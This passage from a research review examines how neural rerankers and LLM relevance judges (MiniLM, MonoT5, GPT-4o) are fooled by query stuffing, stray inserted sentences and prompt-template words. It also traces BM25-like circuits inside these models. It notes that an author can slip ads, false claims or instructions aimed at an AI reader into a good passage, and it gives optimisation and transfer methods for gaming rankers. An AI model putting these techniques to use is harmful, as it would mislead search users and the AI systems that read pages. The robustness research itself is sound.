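| MonoT5-base | 7.6 | 29.3 | 10.5 | 32.8 | 7.2 | 19.8 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 | 27.2 | 16.7 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 15.3 |

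All four models score one passage at a time. MiniLM is the small cross-encoder in which Lu and colleagues traced a computation resembling BM25, and the other three build on T5, a language model from Google. Repeating the query helped in every case, and it also lifted many passages that did not reach first place. With three copies of the query, 50.9% of the random passages reached MiniLM's top five and 61.2% reached MonoT5-base's.

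Inserting only the query's keywords had less effect than inserting the full query. BM25 would score the two insertions almost the same, since words like "how" and "does" have low IDF. The rerankers therefore seem to respond to the query as a phrase as well as to its rarer words.

The position of the inserted query also mattered. With a single copy at the start of a random passage, MiniLM ranked that passage first in 13.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% when the copy was in the middle and 2.3% when it was at the end. The corresponding rates for MonoT5-base were 7.6%, 3.7% and zero. RankT5-base was the exception, with its highest rate, 4.5%, when the copy was in the middle.

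Larger models were not reliably safer. MonoT5-large (770 million parameters) did better than MonoT5-base (220 million) on random passages but worse on scrambled ones. Many of the same altered passages ranked first with both MonoT5-large and BGE-large, a dense retriever. This gives some support to the idea that an author could develop altered passages on a public model and then use them against a hidden one.

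The choice of collection mattered much more than model size. When Tamber and Lin put the query once at the start of a random passage, MonoT5-large ranked that passage first for under 5% of the TREC queries, but for 14.8% of queries about COVID-19 research, 74.6% of financial questions, 85.2% of scientific claims and 98.9% of claims about climate change. They suggest that claims make the attack easier. A claim is already a statement, so a passage that repeats it may look like evidence for it, but that can't explain the result for financial questions. MonoT5 was trained on MS MARCO, which also supplied the TREC passages, so the low TREC rates may partly reflect familiar material.

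BM25 was not tested, but its formula shows roughly what would happen. With the usual constants, inserting a six-word query three times into a 58-word passage, the average length in MS MARCO, would give each query word a score of about 1.47 times its IDF. A word used twice in an average-length passage scores 1.38 times its IDF. Few unaltered passages use every query word even twice, so BM25 would probably rank the stuffed passage near the top. The neural rerankers are therefore probably better than BM25 in this respect, but the improvement is disappointing given what they cost to run.

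Stuffing the query into a page should therefore also get it past a BM25 first stage. A dense retriever is harder to get past with one copy. BGE-base ranked only 1.6% of the random passages in the top five of the whole collection after a single insertion, but 42.9% with three copies of the query.

Tamber and Lin also tested passages that were already fairly good matches for the query, which website owners are more likely to promote than irrelevant ones. They took the passage that each model ranked fifth and added the query once at the start. MonoT5-large then ranked 71.1% of these passages first. This is probably the paper's most useful figure for judging what an ordinary website owner could gain, although it applies only if the four higher-ranked passages have not been changed in the same way.

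### Adding a stray sentence to a good passage

Tamber and Lin also ran the reverse experiment, inserting a random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO into a passage that did answer the query. MS MARCO passages average about three and a half sentences, so one more is a large addition.

The rerankers mostly gave a passage a lower score when it contained a stray sentence. They ranked each altered passage in a list that still included the original, so it could reach first place only by outscoring the original. With the sentence at the start, this happened in 0.4% of cases for MiniLM and 7.2% for RankT5-base. The sentence did less harm at the end, where the rates rose to 6.8% and 14.2%. But the altered passages often still ranked high. In MiniLM's rankings, 62.5% stayed in the top five with the sentence at the start and 92.6% with it at the end. Adding a second stray sentence at the start cut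 the 62.5% to 42.9%.

The two language models graded passages on TREC's scale instead of ranking them. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o almost never gave an unrelated passage a high grade because the query had been inserted into it. It rated at most 0.2% of such passages perfectly relevant, wherever the query was inserted and however often it was repeated. But it also gave the perfect grade to 53.2% of relevant passages that opened with one unrelated sentence, and to 55.7% of those that opened with two. When GPT-4o had written the relevant passages itself, at about 200 words each, the rate was 100%.

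Rewarding an inserted query and overlooking a stray sentence are different failures. In the first, the model treats worthless text as an answer. Avoiding this requires checking whether anything in the passage answers the question, which GPT-4o seems to do well. In the second, the model finds a real answer but ignores the stray text that came with it. Avoiding that is a separate task, because the model has to check whether everything in the passage belongs there.

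Query stuffing can promote any page, but an author who wants to use a stray sentence first needs a good answer to put it in. A language model can now write that answer in seconds. The author can then add an advertisement, a false claim or an instruction aimed at the AI system that reads the page. The content of the sentence made little difference to the rerankers. With a hateful sentence added, 60.6% of passages stayed in MonoT5-large's top five, compared with 52.4% with a random sentence of similar length. GPT-4o gave passages with hateful sentences lower grades, but still graded 41.4% of them as perfect.

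On the grading scale, a 3 is for a passage that "is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer", and a 2 allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". A good passage with one stray sentence fits grade 2 rather well. So the 3s given to 53.2% of these passages are mostly errors, but the fact that 97.9% got at least a 2 is not in itself a failure. A 3 also doesn't mean that a passage ranks first, because many passages can share that grade.

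### Why other judges were easier to fool

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that when language models called a passage relevant and human assessors disagreed, the passage tended to contain more of the query's words. To test whether the words caused the errors, they inserted the query at a random point in 100-word passages of random vocabulary. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 called about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. Two longer prompts, one asking for an explanation and the other for separate judgments of match and trustworthiness, produced fewer such errors.

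Tamber and Lin used the same basic prompt as Alaofi and colleagues and present their near-zero rates as a contrast. The difference is most likely due to the model. GPT-4o was also highly resistant when Alaofi and colleagues tested it as one of nine models. The model that failed on a quarter of their nonsense passages was GPT-4, which is older and more expensive.

GPT-4o's resistance has limits. Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into passages that search systems had returned but that both the human assessors and the model had graded 0. All nine models made more errors on these than on nonsense, though GPT-4 under the basic prompt mostly raised the grade only to 1. Tamber and Lin found a larger effect among passages that GPT-4o had graded 2. Adding the query at the start raised 46.0% of them to a perfect 3 and lowered the grade of about 6%. An inserted query can therefore help a nearly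 relevant passage much more than one on the wrong topic.

### Is repetition fair evidence?

The behavior of these rerankers can be defended as sensible. In text that people write for readers, a passage that contains the whole query is usually about the query, and one that repeats the query's words is even more likely to be. A model trained on such text ought to learn this. Alaofi and colleagues cite evidence that word matching sways human assessors too. On this view, an insertion test only confirms that a useful signal exists, by presenting it where it is false.

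The objection is partly convincing for on-topic passages. A page that puts the reader's question above its answer, as many help pages do, may be easier to use. When MonoT5-large moves such a page from fifth place to first, or GPT-4o raises its grade from 2 to 3, the change isn't clearly a mistake.

Scrambled passages are the cleanest test because this defense doesn't apply to them. A reader can learn nothing from a random string of words, with or without a question in front of it, so any score the passage gains must come from the inserted words. Repetition may be fair evidence that a passage deserves a closer look, but taking that closer look is the cross-encoder's job. MonoT5-large still placed 39.0% of the scrambled passages above all 100 candidates when they contained three copies of the query. Three of the four rerankers did worse on scrambled words than on ordinary random passages. Tamber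 and Lin suspect that coherent text on another subject offsets the effect of the query words, while gibberish does not.

Tests that use scrambled text are limited because the text is unlike anything in the models' training data, and a classifier can learn to flag it. A reranker could fail on gibberish and still rank every real web page correctly.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated query words from meaning in readable text. They took passages that both people and the model under test had judged irrelevant and added one sentence to the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version began "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan", which answers the question without using its words. Another began with a sentence that contained "goldfish" and "grow" only as terms that appear together in an example of word grouping.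 A third began with the bare query.

If a model used query words only as a clue to meaning, the goldfish answer should have helped the most. The four small open models that Yu and colleagues tested varied widely:

- Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, graded the empty word-grouping sentence about as highly as the real answer, and gave most passages a perfect grade once they contained the bare query.
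- Qwen, with 8 billion, mostly kept the word-grouping passages at 0 and was fairly robust to the bare query, as was Mistral.

Most of the models gave the real answer a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues read this as a failure to recognize relevance without matching words, which seems a little harsh for the 2s, since the rest of the passage was still irrelevant. Gemma's behavior is harder to defend. It is also a more direct answer to the objection than gibberish is, because the word-grouping sentence is grammatical and contains the query words but plainly tells the reader nothing about goldfish.

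### Errors on ordinary text

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether word matching also misleads rerankers on passages that nobody has tampered with. They compared BM25 with six rerankers: a commercial model from Cohere, the open model BGE, two models from Jina AI, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which sorted lists of passages.

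The tests use three datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages, LitQA2 asks about details in biomedical papers, and DRUID pairs fact-checked claims with web passages. In DRUID, a passage counts as correct, or "gold", if it contains enough evidence to settle whether the claim is true.

To trace errors to word overlap, Hagström and colleagues calculated for each query

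$$D=\max_{\text{gold passages}}\text{BM25}-\max_{\text{other passages}}\text{BM25}$$

When *D* is negative, a wrong passage matches the query's words better than any correct one does, and BM25 picks the wrong passage. The last two columns of the table split BGE's results at a *D* of −0.5. Each percentage is the share of queries whose top passage was correct.

| Dataset | Queries | BM25 | Best other reranker | BGE, *D* below −0.5 | BGE, all other queries |
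|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NQ | 3,759 | 46% | 85% (GPT-4o) | 31% | 85% |
| LitQA2 | 124 | 67% | 78% (BGE) | 47% | 92% |
| DRUID | 875 | 66% | 73% (BGE and GPT-4o) | 24% | 85% |

The rerankers tended to fail where BM25 failed. On the 20% of DRUID with the lowest values of *D*, GPT-4o was right 32% of the time and Cohere's reranker 10%. DRUID queries average about four passages each, about two of them gold, so choosing at random would be right roughly half the time. Across all of DRUID, the first choice of Cohere's reranker agreed with the BM25 scores for 89% of queries and with the human labels for only 68%.

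This is the best evidence here that word overlap causes errors on ordinary text, but the comparison puts the rerankers at a disadvantage in two ways. DRUID's passages were collected with Cohere's reranker, so the wrong ones had already scored well with a similar model. The rerankers also received only the claim, with no indication that the task was to check it. One DRUID claim is that WikiLeaks published a list of people with secret money in Swiss banks, and one of the wrong passages is a forum post that merely attaches such a list. That post is relevant in the usual sense. When Hagström and colleagues added the claimant's name and asked whether the claim was accurate, GPT-4o's score on DRUID rose from 73% to 83% and BGE's from 73% to 77%.

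A low *D* may also coincide with other problems. Some gold passages match poorly because their subject appears in the page title but not in the text. Putting the title in front of each passage raised BGE's score on NQ from 68% to 76%, but made little difference on DRUID, where many titles were missing or inaccurate.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) conclude in *LLMs as Assessors* that a model's errors had no strong link to query words, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked highly but human assessors had judged irrelevant. The model called about 70% of them relevant. If query words caused these errors, the model should have been most confident about the articles with the highest BM25 scores, which are based on query-word matches. But the rank correlation between its confidence and the BM25 scores was only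 0.26 for one set of queries and 0.28 for the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. All these articles came from the top 100 results, so most probably matched the query fairly well, and a correlation shrinks when one variable hardly varies. The finding does show that counting words can't explain all of Llama's false positives. A model can respond strongly to an inserted query and still make most of its ordinary mistakes for other reasons.

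### Words that echo a reranker's prompt

Words outside the query can also raise a score. MonoT5 completes a template that contains the query, the document and the label "Relevant:", and its score is the probability that the next word is "true". *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) examines whether adding words from the template to a page can raise its score. Unlike keyword stuffing, this doesn't require guessing what people will search for, because the same words might help with every query.

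Inserting words into passages often raised their rank. Some words moved passages up by dozens of places on average in a list of a thousand. The gains were smaller when a language model rewrote the passage so that the words fitted in naturally. Passages already near the top also moved less. The attack did not raise passages ranked by BM25, because the inserted words don't match the query.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. Neutral words that Parry and colleagues included as a comparison sometimes raised scores as much as words from the prompt template, or more, and the largest version of MonoT5 tended to lower scores for the same words that raised them in smaller versions. Some insertions also raised scores in a BERT-style cross-encoder, which has no template. At least part of the gain therefore came from a more general sensitivity to odd text. Large language models prompted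 to grade relevance could in principle be misled in a similar way, but in the experiment by Alaofi and colleagues, most of the larger ones resisted an inserted sentence stating that the passage contained the exact answer.

### Newer rerankers

The rerankers in these experiments are old for the field, and a search found no reports of the same tests on rerankers released in 2026. Work published in 2026 often uses the same few models. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (November 2026) attacks question-answering systems that use MiniLM and a similar model called ELECTRA. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) inserts queries into documents but measures their effect on first-stage retrieval. *From Association to Causation* (2026) includes a larger cross-encoder, which on average ranked keyword-stuffed pages above the real answers, but the test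 used a synthetic collection with only eight topics.

In a follow-up study, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a reranker from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model released in 2025, and inserted queries into passages that human assessors had graded 0 for relevance. Before any training against attacks, 3.08% of the altered passages ranked first. Inserting a random sentence into a top-graded passage raised its score in 21.1% of cases.

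The newer reranker's 3.08% is an average over insertions at the start, middle and end and a version in which a language model worked the query into the text, so it can't be compared directly with MiniLM's 13.0%. Averaging the three positions in the 2025 experiment gives 7.0% for MiniLM and 3.8% for MonoT5-base. The two experiments also used different starting passages and competing candidates, so they don't show whether the newer reranker is safer.

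A single insertion is also weak evidence of what an author could achieve by seeing scores and trying repeatedly. Tamber and colleagues ran a program that made small random edits to irrelevant passages, such as swapping letters or duplicating words, and kept the versions that scored best. It moved 94.2% of the passages to first place with the same reranker. Each round tested 256 versions, and the program needed about 122 rounds on average, or about 31,000 scorings per passage. An author could easily run that many on their own copy of a model, but the volume would be conspicuous on someone else's.

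Listwise reranking remains the largest gap in these tests. Tamber and Lin tested only rerankers that score each passage separately, and GPT-4o graded passages one at a time. A model that sorts twenty passages at once processes the stuffed passage alongside the real answers, which could make the stuffing easier to detect or favor the passage whose wording is closest to the query.

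## Tracing term counting inside the ranking model

Insertion tests show that an extra query word can raise a passage's score, but not why. The model might be counting matching words, or it might be reacting to odd text in general, as the experiments with prompt words suggested. To tell these explanations apart, researchers look for the parts of the model that respond to the extra word and test whether they cause the change in score.

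### Attention heads and the residual stream

The neural rankers in these studies are all transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector. It updates the vectors in a series of layers (12 in the MiniLM cross-encoder). Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from some tokens to others. For each token receiving information, a head assigns the input tokens attention weights that add up to one. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

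Attention heads and feed-forward networks add their output to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The vector is a running total, called the residual stream, and later layers can use whatever earlier layers added. An early head might mark a word as matching the query, and a later head might move that mark to another token. BERT-style rankers compute the score from a special classification token at the start of the input, so a signal affects the score only if it reaches that token.

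Researchers name heads by layer and position, counting from zero. Head 4.9 is head 9 of layer 4.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much one internal value contributes to a difference in score. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted the method to search. It needs two versions of a passage that differ as little as possible. For the query "how long does cooked rice keep", one version could end with an extra "rice" and the other with the filler word "a", which keeps the lengths equal. The experimenter then takes three steps:

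1. Run the model on the filler version and record the score.
2. Run it on the version with the extra "rice", record the score, and store the internal values.
3. Run the filler version again, but replace one value, such as the output of a single head, with the stored value from step 2. The rest of the model continues from there and produces a new score.

The result is the share of the score difference that comes back:

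$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{word}}-s_{\text{filler}}}$$

Suppose the filler version scores 4.0 and the version with the extra "rice" scores 5.0. If copying the output of one head raises the filler version to 4.6, the impact is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. A head with no influence would leave the score at 4.0 and have an impact of zero. Repeating the third step for every head shows which heads carry the signal.

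The measure can mislead when the extra word doesn't raise the score. If the word lowers the score from 4.0 to 3.8, and patching a head gives 3.9, the impact is −0.1 / −0.2 = 0.5. This positive value makes the head look as if it rewards the word, although patching it lowered the score. When the two original scores are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero, so even a small change produces a very large impact. Experimenters therefore have to choose words that reliably raise the score, which makes their test cases unrepresentative.

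### Path patching

A head can influence the score directly or by changing what later heads do, and activation patching measures both effects together. Path patching separates them by following the signal from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver. It takes four runs. The first two, one on each version of the passage, store the model's internal values. In the third, the experimenter runs the filler version with the sender's value from the other version, holds everything else fixed, and recalculates only the receiver. In the fourth, the experimenter puts the receiver's new value into the filler version and measures the score.

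Suppose head A affects the score only by passing a signal to head B. Activation patching might give A an impact of 0.6. Path patching would show that this effect passes through B, with no effect on the direct path from A to the score. Researchers can start at the score and work backward to reconstruct a chain of components, which they call a circuit.

### Retrieval axioms as test pairs

Many researchers use retrieval axioms, formal statements of how a sensible ranking function should behave, to choose which differences between passages to test. *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) is the conference version of the MiniLM study that introduced the stray "Quebec". It matched axioms to the parts of BM25 and built test passages for four of them.

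| Axiom | Edit | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| More query words should raise the score | Append a query word | "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Quebec." |
| Similar words should raise it too | Append a related word | "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Toronto." |
| Each further occurrence should add less | Replace pronouns with the query word, one at a time | "Quebec is in Canada. Quebec is fun." |
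| Irrelevant length should lower the score | Append unrelated sentences | "Quebec is in Canada. Road not taken is written by Frost." |

According to a fifth axiom, rare query words should count for more than common ones. Lu and colleagues tested this by changing the model's stored word vectors instead of the passage.

A ranker that obeys these axioms may still be easy to manipulate, because the first axiom requires it to score a passage higher when a query word is added, even if the word adds no useful information. The formal version of this axiom compares passages of equal length, so the experimenters add a filler word to the passage that doesn't get the query word.

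### Duplicate words in a dense retriever

Chen and colleagues studied TAS-B, a small dense retriever with 6 layers of 12 heads. For each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, they added a query word to the top 100 passages, then kept the 100 queries whose passage scores changed most on average. This favored rare, informative words. For "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", adding "Wellesley" is much more likely to change the score than adding "the".

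Four of the 72 heads stood out: 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. When the researchers copied the outputs of these heads into the filler version, its score rose slightly above that of the version with the extra word. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word mainly attended to its earlier copies in the passage, so the researchers call them duplicate-token heads. The other two heads did not focus on duplicates and probably combine the signal with information from the rest of the passage. By the last two layers, the signal had moved to the classification token.

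TAS-B encodes a passage without seeing the query, so these heads can't count query words specifically. They can only detect that a word occurs more than once. The repetition then affects the passage's vector, which helps the passage if a query contains the word.

The four heads had a large effect on the top tenth of passages for each query and almost none on the bottom tenth, even though those passages also contained a query word. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads amplify an existing sign of relevance but do not create one. Similarly, tests on other kinds of model found that inserting the query into a passage helps more when the passage is nearly relevant than when it is on the wrong topic.

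Two teams repeated the experiment. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, used the original test passages and found the same four heads. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, noticed that the original code put the filler word in a different place from the one the paper described. After correcting this, they found only three of the four heads; head 3.8 was no longer among them.

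Both teams also added the extra word at the start of the passage instead of the end. In van Marken and Petcu's test, the heads that had helped most then had a negative impact. In the test by Savolainen and colleagues, three of the original four heads had the lowest values. The duplicate-token account therefore explains the effect of adding a word at the end, but not the effect of adding it at the start, where insertion tests often found the largest gains.

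The original team had also tried removing query words and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu found that the chosen word occurred in only about a tenth of the passages, so the other passages were identical before and after the removal. This is a simpler explanation than the original team's suggestion that the heads need an existing relevance signal.

Savolainen and colleagues repeated the test with Spanish and Chinese translations of MS MARCO. The signal again started at the added word and moved to the classification token, but no individual heads stood out. They suggest that TAS-B, which was trained on English text, never developed specialized heads for other languages.

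They then tested length by doubling the length of each passage with copies of "guantanamo", a word that appeared in none of the queries or passages, because adding a single irrelevant word had not lowered the score consistently enough to study. Information about length appeared only at the classification token in the later layers. When they added the copies at the end of the passage, almost every attention head had a mild effect, so TAS-B has no obvious counterpart to BM25's length term.

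Van Marken and Petcu added a query word to passages up to eleven times and measured the effect of each further copy. The second added copy lowered the score in about 8% of cases, and the eleventh lowered it in about 39%. In BM25, an added copy never lowers the score if length stays constant. A keyword stuffer who kept adding copies on a TAS-B system would therefore gain little on average and would often lower the passage's score.

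The internal changes are harder to interpret because Van Marken and Petcu discarded every pair in which the extra copy of a query word lowered the score. Their finding that certain attention heads show diminishing returns therefore applies only to the remaining pairs. In those pairs, after about five copies, the score depended mainly on the query's other words and no longer on the repeated one.

### A BM25-like circuit in MiniLM

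Unlike TAS-B, MiniLM can compare the words of the query and the passage directly. Lu and colleagues used path patching to trace how it does this, on 2,000 pairs with either a query word or a similar word added. They worked backward from the score, but the process is easier to follow from the beginning.

Thirteen "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8 connect each query word with the same word in the passage and, more weakly, with similar words. Across word pairs, the attention weights in these heads had an average correlation of 0.50 with similarity of meaning, compared with 0.13 in other heads. Adding up a query word's attention to every word in the passage gives a soft count of matches. If the query word is "Quebec", each "Quebec" in the passage adds a lot to the count and each "Toronto" adds less, even though a passage about Toronto may be useless to someone asking about Quebec.

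Lu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these heads by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. The mean score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for passages with an added query word and from −2.0 to −4.6 for passages with an added similar word.

The soft count levels off as a word recurs, like the term frequency component of BM25. This is probably in part because the attention weights for a query word add up to one, which limits its total attention to the passage however many copies an author adds.

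The evidence on length is less clear. The paper's main text reports that attention to the query word falls as irrelevant sentences are added, but the appendix reports that attention rises for all the passage's words while the score falls. Adding irrelevant text does change the score, but the paper does not establish that the matching heads apply a BM25-style length discount.

In heads 8.10 and 9.11, every query word attends mainly to the one or two rarest words in the query, which spreads those words' match signal across the whole query. BM25 has no such step, which is one reason to call the circuit a variant of BM25 rather than a copy.

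Four heads in layer 10 then move the signal from the query words to the classification token, which the model uses to compute the score. Head 10.1 attends mainly to the rarest query words, heads 10.4 and 10.7 to fairly rare ones, and head 10.10 to common ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Lu and colleagues report a correlation between attention and IDF of 0.88 for head 10.1 but only 0.21 for head 10.10. Exact and similar matches pass through the same four heads, but exact matches have a larger effect.

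*Storing word rarity.* BM25 looks up a word's IDF in a table. MiniLM appears to store something similar in its embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. Lu and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into simple patterns, ordered by strength. The strongest pattern assigns one number to each vocabulary entry. These numbers have a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so lower numbers tend to go with rarer words.

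A correlation alone doesn't show that the model uses these numbers, so the researchers changed them. For the query "computer science department number", they compared a passage that repeated only "computer" with one that repeated only "science". When they edited the number for "computer" to make the word seem rarer, the "computer" passage's score rose more than the "science" passage's score. Making the word seem more common lowered the "computer" passage's score, apart from small irregularities at some edit strengths. The same editing method might also help defend a ranker.

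### How well the formula fits

If the circuit works like BM25, a simple formula based on its parts should predict MiniLM's scores. Lu and colleagues fitted one of this form:

$$\text{score}(q,d)\approx\sum_i\left(a_i r_i+b_i m_i+c_i r_i m_i\right)$$

Here *r* is the rarity number for query word *i*, with its sign reversed, and *m* is the word's soft count, a weighted sum over the 13 matching heads. Their product corresponds to IDF multiplied by term frequency in BM25. The team fitted the weights on 80% of a set of MS MARCO pairs with queries of up to five tokens, then tested the formula on the rest.

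The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with MiniLM's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25. Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounts for about 67% of the variation in the scores and BM25 for about 18%. The comparison favors the formula because it uses values from inside MiniLM and weights fitted to MiniLM's scores, while BM25 has only two constants to adjust. Even so, 67% is a lot for a formula that leaves out the feed-forward networks and most of the attention heads.

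A further test used the top ten BM25 results for queries from 12 other collections, on subjects from finance to COVID-19. The median correlation was 0.84. However, the researchers fitted new weights for each query length on part of this data, so the test shows that the form of the calculation carries over but doesn't show that one fixed set of weights works everywhere.

The formula was less successful at ranking. This table gives the average nDCG@10 in the same test.

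| Method | nDCG@10 |
|---|---:|
| MiniLM | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 0.53 |
| Formula with random inputs | 0.35 |

Lu and colleagues describe the formula as reaching 88% of MiniLM's effectiveness, but random inputs reach 69%, so the formula covers a little under two thirds of the gap between random inputs and the full model. It also ranks passages worse than BM25 does, even though it predicts MiniLM's scores much better. The third of the variation in MiniLM's scores that the formula doesn't explain therefore includes much of what lets MiniLM order close candidates correctly.

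Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other word-matching formulas might describe the circuit just as well as BM25. They have strong evidence that MiniLM combines soft word counts with word rarity, but weaker evidence that it combines them the way BM25 does.

### Three cross-encoders compared

The circuit comes from a single model. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) compared the 33-million-parameter MiniLM with two larger cross-encoders, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. They used queries from the TREC Deep Learning tracks and from six collections outside the models' training data. Path patching would have required too much computation at this scale, so they estimated each component's contribution from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. They also blocked some of the connections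 to see what the models lost.

The results support the MiniLM circuit. Eight of the ten heads that contributed most to MiniLM's decisions were among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues had identified. A random selection of ten from the model's 144 heads would include about one matching head. MiniLM also relied on largely the same components in every collection.

The two MonoBERT models relied on different components for different collections, so a detailed circuit found on one subject might not describe how they rank passages on another. The process was broadly similar in all three models: information passes between the query and passage in the early and middle layers, then accumulates in the query words, and reaches the classification token near the end. MonoBERT-large does more of the final processing at the classification token than MiniLM, which has mostly finished by then.

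Vast and colleagues also compared attention in relevant and irrelevant passages. When the irrelevant passages were random, the matching heads were much more active in the relevant ones. The difference shrank when the irrelevant passages came from search results and so shared more words with the query. In MonoBERT-large, the two strongest heads then no longer stood out. The heads' response to shared words is a plausible internal cause of the word-overlap errors that Hagström and colleagues found on ordinary text.

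Vast and colleagues stopped MiniLM's classification token from attending to any other token, which should have left it with no information about the query or the passage. MiniLM still kept about 80% of its ranking quality. The researchers had set the token's attention weights on other tokens to zero but had not rescaled its weight on itself. That weight still varied with the passage, so some information leaked through.

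They then removed all attention except this one weight and raised it from zero to one, using a query and an unrelated passage. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. Neither MonoBERT model showed a steady rise. Several of MiniLM's attention heads were also more active between the query and the passage when the passage was irrelevant. Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM detects signs that a passage is not relevant, and predicts a higher probability of relevance when it detects none.

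The evidence for this is limited because the test used only one query and one passage, and removing nearly all of the model's attention puts it far outside normal operating conditions. A second MiniLM, trained with harder irrelevant examples, predicted "relevant" regardless of the weight. This is consistent with a favorable default but doesn't show how the model uses that default on ordinary text.

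The finding may be compatible with the circuit, in which matching words raise the score, although the two seem to conflict. MiniLM could start from a favorable score and lower it when a query word has no match. Removing the matching heads' information would then make every passage look like a mismatch, which agrees with the drop to −4.4. If this is right, adding a query word helps by preventing that reduction, and further copies should help less once the word has a match.

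### Relevance inside large language models

LLM rerankers have many more components, and researchers know less about how they use word counts. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 1,024 attention heads and no special training for ranking. They asked it whether a passage answered a query, or whether one passage was more relevant than another, and measured its preference for "yes" over "no".

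They replaced a relevant passage with an irrelevant one instead of adding a word, then copied values from the run with the relevant passage to see which would restore the "yes". Values at the passage and query mattered most in the early layers, and those at the instruction mattered most in the middle layers. From about layer 15 of 32, the signal moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The pattern was similar for both questions, and Qwen and Mistral models of about the same size also processed the information in stages.

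To test whether particular heads were necessary, the researchers replaced the outputs of the 80 most influential heads with average values. On the single-passage question, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.91 to 0.47, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to 80 random heads had no effect. When the model reranked BM25 results, replacing the influential heads' outputs lowered nDCG@10 from 0.62 to 0.51, the same as BM25's original order.

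Relevance judgments therefore depend heavily on less than a tenth of the heads. But two whole passages differ in meaning, wording and detail, so this experiment can't show whether any of those heads count query words. The heads that connected query and passage words each had a small effect, about 0.1 at most, so Llama may have no counterpart to MiniLM's few dominant heads.

Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, looked more directly at word matching. They studied RankLLaMA, a reranker made by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to score passages. They compared the original and trained models on 1,000 relevant query-passage pairs, measuring the shares of attention to identical words, to rare words, and from the passage to the query.

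Training RankLLaMA increased attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19 and attention from the passage to the query in layers 8 to 22. Attention between identical words generally fell, especially from layer 11 onward. This contrasts with the MiniLM account, in which exact matches are central, but it doesn't show that RankLLaMA ignores exact matches. The measure covered identical words anywhere in the input, including a word's attention to itself, so the decline may have little to do with matches between query and passage. The original model may also have attended to repeated words more than reranking requires.

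The layers with increased attention to rare words and to the query overlap with those where training mattered most. Perlman and colleagues kept the trained feed-forward networks but restored most attention layers to their original state. The total improvement in nDCG was from 0.20 to 0.91, and keeping the trained attention in six consecutive layers between 10 and 18 recovered more than half of it. The test was easy, with one relevant passage among 99 random ones for each of 50 queries. The overlap is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not change attention to rare words alone and measure the effect on ranking.

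### From one added word to a stuffed page

Patching gives strong evidence that TAS-B and MiniLM use repeated words, because the experimenter changes an internal value and observes the effect on the score. It is much weaker evidence that someone could outrank other pages by filling a page with query words. Chen and colleagues chose queries for which an added word had a large effect, and their passages already ranked fairly high, so they were easier to promote than most pages a spammer might start with.

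A higher score doesn't always produce a higher rank. If adding "rice" raises a passage's score from 4.0 to 5.0 and the passage ranked above it has 7.0, the order stays the same. Multiplying the effect of one added word by ten also doesn't reliably predict the effect of adding ten, since the eleventh copy often lowered TAS-B's score. Even for MiniLM, the fitted formula leaves a third of the variation unexplained on normal passages, and a page of repeated words would be unlike the passages used to fit it.

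Writers who have a model's weights have little need to understand its circuit, because they can score each draft and keep the best. The circuit could still suggest edits to try on a ranker of the same kind whose weights they can't see. For example, a writer might use each rare query word once and add related terms, instead of repeating one word ten times. The page would look more natural than keyword stuffing and might be harder for a filter to catch. But none of these teams wrote full pages this way and ranked them against competing pages, so the size of the advantage, if there is one, is unknown.

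## Matched human and machine texts: which do rankers prefer?

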